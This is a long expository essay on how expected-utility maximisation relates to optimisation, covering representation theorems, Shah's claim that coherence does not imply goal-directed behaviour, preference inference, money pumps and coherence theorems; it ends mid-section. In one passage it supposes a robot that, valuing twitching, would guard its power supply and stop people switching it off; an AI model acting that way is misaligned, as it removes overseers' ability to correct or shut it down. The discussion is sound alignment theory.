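# Expected-utility maximisation and optimisation: how they differ and how they might be connected

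## What expected-utility maximisation and optimisation each describe

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and formal philosophy. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome of an action a number for how much she values it, weights that number by how likely she thinks the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest total. Optimisation here means steering part of the world into a few of the many states it could occupy, as when someone sorts a shuffled deck of cards. Researchers use both ideas to describe agents, including AI systems, and can easily move from one to the other. That move needs an argument, because expected-utility theory concerns how well a choice fits the chooser's own beliefs and values, while optimisation concerns what happens in the world afterwards.

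### Choosing by expected utility

A probability is a number between 0 and 1. In most modern versions of the theory it measures how confident the agent is that something is true, though the same mathematics works for objective chances. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. It is neither money nor pleasure, and it need not be selfish: a parent who would die to save a child simply has a higher utility for the outcome in which the child lives. A lottery, or gamble, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

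EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

An expected-utility maximiser prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild says that decision theorists commonly use this rule to identify the rational act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. For her, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without it has utility 10.

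| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So she should take it. But if her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same and the numbers change to 8 for free and dry, 4 for encumbered and 2 for wet, she should leave it. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The right choice therefore depends on the spacing between the outcomes as well as their order, so we need a way to determine that spacing.

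### Where the numbers come from

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to use risk to measure the spacing between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays, in which you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, you consider a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its only prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

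The procedure assumes that you value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for doing so that starts from preferences alone. They showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C. Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, then for any D, she likes a lottery between B and D at least as much as a lottery between A and D at the same odds.

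The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet these four conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function orders the lotteries as she does. The set of lotteries must also contain every mixture of its members. Results like this, which show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as expected-utility maximisation, are called representation theorems. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) notes that the result is surprising because there are uncountably many lotteries, yet one number per outcome encodes the agent's preferences among all of them.

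The proof works like the holiday example. By continuity, the agent finds each outcome exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, a prize inside a larger lottery can be swapped for its equivalent. For example, in an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, Bangkok can be replaced with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so the original lottery has a utility of 3/8, the average of Bangkok's 3/4 and Amsterdam's 0. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

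The resulting scale has no natural zero and no natural unit. Your attitude to risk determines where Bangkok lies between the two ends, but it leaves you free to put any numbers at the ends, provided that Cardiff's is the higher. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and every new utility is four times the old one plus one. In general, two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries always stand in the relation

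u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0,

which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Fahrenheit and Celsius stand in the same relation. No choice depends on a and b, because the change turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b and so preserves the order. What survives the change is the ratio between gaps: on both holiday scales Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three times Cardiff's lead over Bangkok. The level of a utility carries no such information, and neither does a comparison between people. Two travellers may agree on every lottery over the three cities even though one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot.

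How much do the four conditions rule out? Continuity sounds absurd to people who would accept no chance of death, however small, for the sake of $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is in more trouble. In a version of a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. You first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Then you choose again, with the prize on tickets 35 to 100 cut to nothing in both options. Many people take the certain $2,400 the first time and the chance of $2,500 the second. No utility function for money fits both choices. The 66 tickets on which the options agree cancel out, so the first choice requires

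0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

and the second requires the reverse. Whether this counts against the people or against the axiom is still in dispute. Either way, the theorem has some bite once the outcomes are sums of money and nothing else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from an agent's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world. He proved that if her ranking of these acts obeys his axioms, it determines a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For example, if she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she evidently thinks heads is more likely.

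In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran describes the orthodox view of these theorems, which treats preference as the basic concept. On standard interpretations, the probabilities and utilities are not themselves fundamentally real. The agent need not calculate anything, as long as her preferences form a pattern that someone else could describe as the result of calculating expected utilities. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, but many economists identify it with the choices themselves. On the economists' reading, completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent faced with two options must choose one. Their reading also makes it easy to apply the theory to things that make no judgements at all.

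### Steering the world

Optimisation, in the informal sense, is a process that leads dependably from many possible starting points to one of a few end points. Sorting a deck of cards is an example. A deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, and a person or a machine can start from any of them and end at the one order in which the suits and ranks all run in sequence. A stricter definition adds that the process must still get there when something disturbs it along the way, such as someone dropping half the deck on the floor.

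This description doesn't refer to beliefs or require the process to compare options. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theoretical foundations of agency, acknowledges that usage is not yet uniform. The group uses "optimisation" for the general phenomenon and "agent" for a special type of optimisation process, one that can be said to be "trying" to bring about its changes. Its example of something that is not trying is a ball rolling into a valley.

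The ball in the valley is a very pure case of optimisation without choice. It comes to rest on the valley floor wherever on the slopes it is released, and it returns if pushed partway back up. It doesn't represent the valley or choose between alternatives, and it has no attitude to risk from which we could measure a utility. Optimisation also includes much more elaborate systems. The online introduction to optimisation *Draft* contrasts objects that fall to the floor of a crater with a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. The objects reach the floor almost regardless of their internal structure, but the rocket's sensors, computers and cooling must be just right before it even leaves the ground. Both end up in a small part of the region where they could have ended up. The rocket's feat is more impressive, but counting starting points and end points alone doesn't explain why.

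In the opposite case, the walker with the umbrella has her original utilities but believes that the probability of rain is only 0.1. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it. If it actually rains every day where she lives, she gets wet every day, which is the worst outcome on her own scale, even though each morning's choice is correct by the standard of expected-utility theory.

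She might learn from getting soaked, but the axioms do not guarantee it. If she is certain that the chance of rain is 0.1 each day whatever the weather was before, she will put a month of soaking down to bad luck, and she can leave the umbrella behind on the thirty-first morning without being inconsistent. Decision theorists know this and mostly regard it as outside their subject. Daniel Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, quotes the philosopher Ellery Eells, who wrote that a rational person acts on her own assessments of what is good and what is probable, and that how true or sound those assessments are is "regarded as a separate question".

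### From choosing well to succeeding

That separate question became a research project in the summer of 2022. Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, then doctoral students at the University of California, Irvine, were fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings scholars from other fields to work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. With two alignment researchers, they asked what connects an agent that maximises expected utility with an agent that succeeds in action. Herrmann posted the group's list of possible projects on 30 June and their first steps on this one on 5 August. They wanted the connection because knowing a sophisticated expected-utility maximiser's goal ought to let someone infer something about how the world will go, but as things stand it may not.

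The theory may not predict anything. An observer can give the ball a utility function that is highest on the valley floor and say that the ball maximises it, without having measured any preferences. The observer can also give a motionless rock a utility function that is highest when it stays put. Even the Allais choices become consistent if one counts "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a worse outcome than plain nothing. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict what a system will do from the fact that it is an expected-utility maximiser, unless we have independent grounds for deciding what the outcomes are and what the system wants.

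Even when the utilities are plain, as in the walker's case, her beliefs may be wrong. An observer who knows her utilities and beliefs can predict that she will leave the umbrella behind, but he has to look at the sky to predict that she will get wet. Inferring what she gets from what she wants requires a further premise about how her beliefs match the world, and the axioms do not supply one.

Even when an agent's beliefs are correct, expected utility and a measure of optimisation may rank her actions differently. Suppose the walker correctly believes that the chance of rain is 0.6. With the original utilities, she is right to take the umbrella. But if an observer treats "free and dry" as the target, taking the umbrella never achieves it, while leaving it at home does so 40 per cent of the time. If he widens the target to "dry", taking the umbrella always succeeds and leaving it still succeeds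 40 per cent of the time. His verdict therefore changes with the outcomes he includes in the target, whereas her choice depends on the size of the differences between her utilities. Using her whole ranking of the outcomes instead of a target would not solve this, because both sets of utilities in the umbrella example give the same ranking but lead her to opposite choices.

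## Why any behaviour can be said to maximise some utility function

It is easy to fit a utility function even to a rock, and this matters because people have drawn large conclusions from the premise that some future AI system will be an expected-utility maximiser. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, set out to show that one of these conclusions does not follow. The reasoning he opposed starts from coherence arguments, which are meant to show that anyone who departs from expected-utility theory accepts an avoidable loss, in that some other strategy never does worse than theirs and is certain to do better in at least one situation. An agent much cleverer than us would notice any such failing that we could notice, and would correct it if that were worth the trouble, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. The reasoning concludes that the agent would therefore pursue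 goals, which is dangerous if the goal is even slightly wrong.

Shah disputed only the last step. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs his objection from two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal. Shah left "goal-directed" to intuition, so the second premise rests on our sense that a rock, for example, has no goals, which seems firm enough. He proved the first premise using a construction that others had found before him.

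### A utility function for every policy

Take any system and write down its policy π, the rule that gives its action after each possible history of observations. Then define a utility for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Total utility is the sum of these values over the system's life. Over ten steps the system scores 10, and anything that departs from the policy at least once scores at most 9. U depends on the action and not on its consequences, so the prescribed action is worth 1 whatever probabilities the system assigns to those consequences.

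The construction can fail when a system can affect how long it runs. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step 3. Following the policy scores 3. If the robot stayed on at step 3 and then followed its policy for ten more steps, it would score 2 + 0 + 10 = 12, so switching off no longer maximises U. We can fix this by giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. Staying on then scores 2, and the original policy is best again.

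For the rock, U is 1 when it lies still and 1 when it rolls after someone kicks it. Shah's own example was a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator drives its motors. A random device has no fixed rule from histories to actions, but an observer can still find a utility function that it maximises, either by counting the generator's output as part of the history or by giving every action the same utility, so that all actions tie for best. By this standard, even a robot that breaks down is maximising a utility function, one that is highest when it breaks down at that time.

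A robot that values twitching and wants as much of it as possible has a reason to guard its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. The random twitcher has no such reason and will do neither, although it maximises its own utility function perfectly. Fernandez thinks Shah missed something important but agrees with him about these two robots.

None of this undermines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms mostly concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only which history happened sees no lotteries. She can get a complete and transitive ordering just by ranking that history above the rest. The theorem is more useful to an agent who already has preferences and is unsure what her actions will bring about.

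The observer has to know the whole policy before she can write down U, and all she can then derive from U is that same policy. Fernandez compares this to the explanation "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

### How finely may outcomes be described?

Philosophers had already encountered this problem with people. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome described Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity. Filipović (2024) recounts Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it is cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home, and cultured to turn it down for Rome.

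The usual way to defend Maurice as rational is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. He then prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home with cowardice, so his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome asked how far this kind of redescription could go. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can make the preferences transitive by splitting A into "A when the alternative is B", which goes at the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative is C", which goes at the bottom. This works for Maurice, but it works equally well for Herb, an investor Filipović invented. Herb cares only about his returns, yet he picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat because of odd feelings about each pairing. If we accept Herb's preferences as transitive on these grounds, we have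 to accept everyone's, and transitivity rules nothing out.

Shah's construction is the most extreme version of this recipe. It defines an outcome as a whole history together with the action just taken, so the same outcome never appears in two different choices, and no two choices can conflict.

Broome's remedy was to distinguish outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might count as such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list would not. This remedy requires deciding which preferences are rational in themselves, which many decision theorists had hoped to avoid by requiring only consistency.

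James Dreier used a thought experiment to try to rely on consistency alone. To pass his test, Maurice must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because refusing the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that people with good reasons can fail this test. Mauricette has the same circle of preferences as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay at home than ski, whatever the alternative. Filipović adds that Herb can pass the test simply by having the right imaginary preferences as well.

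Mamou proposes that the description include everything that matters to the agent before anyone applies the axioms, and leaves what makes a description good to a separate theory. But Herb can say that the pairings matter to him. Filipović concludes that any rule for splitting outcomes either follows the agent's own interests, and so allows nearly any split, or overrides them, and so needs a justification from outside decision theory.

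The same choice arises for the most popular reply to Shah, which is to let utility depend only on the current state of the world, not on the history that led to it. This rules out some behaviour. Suppose a system is in one of three rooms, A, B or C. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the next room, and it gets a fixed utility for the room it is in. If it circles for thirty steps, it gets 10·(u(A) + u(B) + u(C)). If it goes to the best room and stays there, it gets thirty times that room's utility, apart from a step or two on the way. Over a long enough run, circling can match this only if all three rooms are equally good. So a system that keeps circling either is indifferent between the rooms or isn't maximising a utility of this kind.

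The restriction to states achieves only a little. Indifference between the rooms can still explain the circling, unless each move makes the system give up something it would rather keep. Circling also becomes optimal again if a room's utility can change over time, with B best at the first step, C at the second and A at the third. And if a state is a complete physical snapshot, it can record much of the history, because it includes footprints, memories and logbook entries. Shah doubted that the restriction would rescue the argument unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features that people care about.

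That restriction does not follow from any theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether they are snapshots or histories. People don't obey the restriction either. A marathon runner wants to have reached the finish on foot, and she would not be satisfied with an identical scene at the finish line if she had taken a bus most of the way.

Defenders of the original argument reply that training will produce the goal-directed behaviour that the theorem does not guarantee, because an AI system graded on later results will score worse if it runs in circles. They may well be right, and Shah has said that he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. But this is now a claim about how people train AI systems, so it needs evidence about training.

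### What behaviour leaves open about the goal

Suppose a system has a goal and we want to infer it. If the system were a perfect maximiser, we could look for a utility function that its behaviour maximises. But people are not perfect maximisers. For example, a walker who gets soaked every day because she expects sunshine does not want to be wet. To infer what she wants from what she does, we also need to know what kinds of mistakes she makes.

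Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this precise. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and stands for what she wants. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit her if

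p(R) = π,

where π is the policy she actually follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely. Even so, every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: whatever R is, let p be the planner that outputs π no matter what reward it receives.

They go on to describe three pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy at all. Applied to the walker, they come out like this:

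| Planner | Reward | The walker, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Wants to leave the umbrella behind, and succeeds every morning |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Hates leaving it behind, and does so every morning |

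The reward in the middle row is Shah's utility function, defined over states instead of histories. Shah shows that we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it maximises some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann allow that a system may fail to maximise anything, and find that its behaviour is then compatible with any reward function.

The uncertainty could lead an assistant to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could achieve. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would give it a regret at least half as large as the maximum possible.

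The readings in the table may seem silly, but a preference for simple explanations does little to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the walker yields her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table takes only a little extra code once one has the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

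The sensible account of her is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail and human biases are intricate. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais choices. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make the sensible account as short as "0".

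Their point about opposites does not depend on a conjecture. If we start with the sensible account, reverse her reward, and make the planner aim for the reverse of the reward it receives, the two changes cancel out and the policy stays the same. The new program is hardly any longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether she wants to be dry or wet.

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think a machine would also need some to work out what people want.

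### Other circumstances and simpler models

In everyday life we would find out what the walker wants by changing her circumstances. If we showed her a black sky and she reached for the umbrella, we would conclude that she had wanted to be dry all along and had misjudged the weather. Broome notes in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that economists who identify preference with choice often include hypothetical choices like this one.

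Shah agreed that the claim that a system maximises expected utility can have content if we know what the system would do in other circumstances. But a complete policy already specifies what the walker does under a black sky, and the pairs in the table fit that behaviour too. The test works because we assume that being dry is the same outcome under both skies and that the walker is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Shah objected to an argument that starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent, and we can't infer from that fact what the system would do under a different sky.

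Fernandez accepts both of Shah's premises but thinks a better question is whether it is a good idea to model the system as an expected-utility maximiser. Most of us could not work through a chess program's code by hand, but we can predict its moves fairly well by asking what we would do to win. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. So Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser, and that it seems goal-directed to you if modelling it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it.

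Shah answered that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a strong objection to the version that depends on the observer. It is a weaker objection to the version about shortest programs, because that version doesn't depend on what the owner knows about electronics, and the choice of programming language changes the comparison only by a fixed amount.

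That version has its own difficulty, because the shortest program that reproduces a chess engine's moves may be the engine's own code, and we would still have to decide whether running that code counts as modelling a maximiser or a mechanism. Fernandez's proposal also needs a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, namely that the engine is competent. It can separate the chess engine from the twitching robot because it only compares treating a system as a maximiser with treating it as a mechanism, and leaves out the possibility that the engine might be a hopeless player that is trying to lose. Assuming competence is safe for a chess engine, but formal measures of goal-directedness that favour simple utility functions need the same sort of assumption.

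### Maximising on the inside

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, traced the confusion to two readings of "expected-utility maximiser". On what he calls the behavioural reading, a system's utility function is whatever function fits its behaviour, and Shah has shown that one always exists. The other reading refers to the system's internal workings. For example, a committee might adjourn every week without a decision because its members all enjoy delay, or because half want to sell the building, half want to extend it, and neither half will give way. The minutes would be the same in both cases, but only the divided committee has a conflict to resolve, and we would expect it to behave differently after resolving it.

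The internal reading makes the theory testable, provided that we can find the preferences. Ngo doubts that anyone yet knows how. When people try to say which internal feature of a system counts as a preference, they tend to define it by behaviour, as whatever makes the system favour certain outcomes across a range of situations, so Shah's objection applies again.

Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We can prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. A critic replied that a theory of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but said it still wouldn't help someone design an artificial liver.

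The internal reading is clearest when programmers have written a utility function into a machine and the machine uses it to choose actions. Shah expected most such systems to be goal-directed, because a function that somebody can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions are the ones that look like goals. If nobody wrote the function down, anyone who calls the system a maximiser in this sense still has to identify what inside it the preferences are.

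## How resources and exploitability make the claim testable

Nobody can test the bare claim that a system maximises a utility function, because a function that rewards whatever the system does will fit any system. Coherence arguments make the claim testable by considering what the system avoidably gives up. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes this loss in terms of trades, where someone makes the agent a series of offers that together are sure to leave it with less of something it values.

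### Three dollars for the same slice

A diner has a slice of mushroom pizza. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom, anchovy to pepperoni, and mushroom to anchovy, and she would pay $1 for any of these swaps. A waiter who knows this swaps her mushroom slice for pepperoni, then the pepperoni for anchovy, then the anchovy for mushroom, charging $1 each time. She ends up with the slice she started with and $3 less. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a similar pizza example, with a loss of one penny, to introduce dominated strategies, which are worse than some other available strategy. The diner's strategy is dominated because she would have had the same slice and $3 more if she had refused every swap.

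Suppose she has a utility function U over what she ends up holding, which is a topping and a sum of money, and treats each swap as the last. If she began with $10, her purchases require

U(pepperoni, $9) ≥ U(mushroom, $10)

U(anchovy, $8) ≥ U(pepperoni, $9)

U(mushroom, $7) ≥ U(anchovy, $8)

and therefore U(mushroom, $7) ≥ U(mushroom, $10). If she would rather have more money with the same topping, this is false, so there is no such function. She need not value every dollar equally, as long as she values each one a little.

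But perhaps she enjoys swapping. If each swap is worth $1.50 to her, she gains 50 cents every time and ends the evening $1.50 better off by her own standards. Her utility function is then defined over histories of swaps, and the waiter's profit is no evidence that she fails to maximise it. Or she may want to get rid of her money. The pump refutes only the hypothesis that she cares about just toppings and money, and wants more money.

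Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz's *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead, who might be expected to refuse the first of the three offers in the earlier pump. In the pizza example, the waiter tells the diner in advance about three new offers. He will first offer to go away for $1. If she declines, he will offer anchovy for her mushroom slice, and if she declines that too, he will offer pepperoni for it. She reasons backwards. She would accept the pepperoni, because she prefers it to mushroom. She would therefore accept the anchovy before it, because she prefers anchovy to pepperoni. So she will end up with anchovy unless she pays now, and she prefers having mushroom and $1 less to having anchovy. She pays to keep a slice she could have kept for nothing by declining every offer.

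### What can serve as money

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that money is essential to this kind of test. If the swaps were free, the diner would cycle through the toppings, as she might if she were indifferent between them. Her payments are evidence of a preference because more money is better, other things being equal, and because money adds up, so three payments of $1 make a loss of $3. Wentworth called anything with these two properties a measuring stick of utility.

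An agent need not want the resource for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about how many lives he saves. If he buys a $1 million transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved two more people and kept $900,000 to spend on others. As long as each option is small compared with his budget, he can avoid such mistakes only by acting as though he had a price per life, buying whatever saves lives more cheaply and refusing whatever costs more. An observer can estimate that price from the administrator's purchases, even if the idea of putting a price on life would horrify him.

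Wentworth used resources to connect coherence with optimisation. People worry about things that steer part of the world into a small set of states, not about a rock that maximises utility by lying still. Money and energy help with steering almost regardless of which states are the target. So he expected most things that steer the world this way to seek resources, and expected those that waste resources to steer less effectively. He called this an intuitive argument that still needed mathematics.

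The mathematics would need a way to recognise resources without first knowing what agents want. Wentworth asked what program someone could run on a simulated world with strange physics to find all the resources in it. He called this the measuring stick problem and left it open. A good answer would start from physics alone, because he hoped to use the resources to find the agents. One reader pointed out that more of a resource can make you worse off if your enemy controls it, so the program would also have to find "you" and determine which resources you control. Another reader asked whether a person with no money or contacts but an excellent understanding of the world has any resources, given that she could soon acquire them.

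### Caring about the final state

By 2024 Wentworth preferred a different approach that needs no resource, which he and David Lorell presented in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. They consider a system that takes a fixed number of steps. At each step it chooses an action, which can depend on the time and its current state, and the action and state determine the next state. Only the final state has any value.

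Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only if all the final states are equally valuable. The system that keeps circling through rooms A, B and C is an example. Two steps before the end, it can still finish in any room. If it is in A at that point, it will finish in C, so for the policy to be optimal, C must be at least as valuable as the other rooms. Likewise, it will finish in A if it is in B, and in B if it is in C, so all three rooms must be equally valuable. Earlier, giving the rooms different values at different times could justify the circling, but it can't here because only the last step counts.

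For the general proof, let V(S, t) be the best final value that the system can still reach from state S at time t. Working backwards from the end,

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states S′ that it can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Now suppose that X and Y are both within reach of two different states, and the policy moves to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have the same V. And if the system would finish in F from X and in G from Y, then F and G must have the same final value.

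Each inconsistency of this kind requires two final states to have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, they must all have the same value. Otherwise the final states form at least two groups, and we can rank the groups so that the policy always ends in the best one it can reach. This ranking would be impossible only if the policy's choices between groups formed a cycle, but groups in a cycle must have equal value, so they would already be a single group.

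The theorem doesn't involve trades, and nobody has to try to exploit the system. But we do have to know what the system would do from several starting points, because we can always explain a single run by giving the highest value to the state it ends in. We also need to know what else the system could have done. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a policy of staying put when every other state is within reach. A rock that cannot move also stays put, but it has only one option in each state, so its policy is optimal for any values. If each state includes a record of the path that led to it, no two paths meet, so the inconsistencies disappear.

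Wentworth and Lorell consider the absence of uncertainty the main limitation of their theorem. Their proof fails if the system can't tell which state it is in, so the theorem covers utility but not yet expected utility. They think it extends easily to policies that are only nearly optimal, where an inconsistency shows that two values are close instead of equal.

### Options already turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people usually cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem specify which preferences fit a utility function, but do not address losses. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* made a similar complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and recommended others instead, including the Dutch book theorems.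 These show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this constrains their beliefs, not their preferences.

Wald's complete class theorem comes closer. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and Thornley doubts that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

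Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding $1 to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function fits her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus $1, although she prefers the egg plus $1 to the egg alone. Whether a small improvement reveals a gap depends on what else we assume about rational preference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which it does, and conclude that such cases need not show any problem for rational choice.

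Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses a pump that Ruth Chang suggested for agents like this one. The agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg minus $1. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up paying $1 for an egg she already had.

Under Thornley's rule, she never chooses anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg, she can't accept the egg minus $1, so she keeps the album. The rule doesn't leave her worse off, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus $1 to the album.

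Thornley proves that the rule can never make her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees both the offers and her own responses. Suppose the rule forbids her to take X because she turned down something better, Y, and her only other option is Z, which she likes less than X. By transitivity, she also likes Z less than Y. She must then have turned down Y knowing that everything she could get afterwards was worse, and she would not have done that.

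Gustafsson thinks it irrational to let past options affect your preferences in this way. Thornley replies that for predicting or designing AI, what matters is whether a capable system could follow such a rule, not whether the rule is rational. He also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. The assumption is still common. Adam Elga and Gustafsson also make it in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), which constructs a pump against people who care whether a bet's odds are known.

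Rohin Shah, who had made a related objection to coherence arguments, thought Thornley was being unfair to the people he quoted, because all theorems have conditions and summaries in English usually leave some out. He offered a small theorem showing that if an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences are transitive. But Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. By the end of the exchange, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made the mistake Thornley alleged.

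### A contract between subagents

Even if an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences, it might gain by completing them. This would be one source of the pressure that Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes. In 2019 Wentworth had argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation, and that it resembles a committee whose members, or subagents, each have a utility function and a veto. He changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell explain why. Their committee consists of John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

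| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
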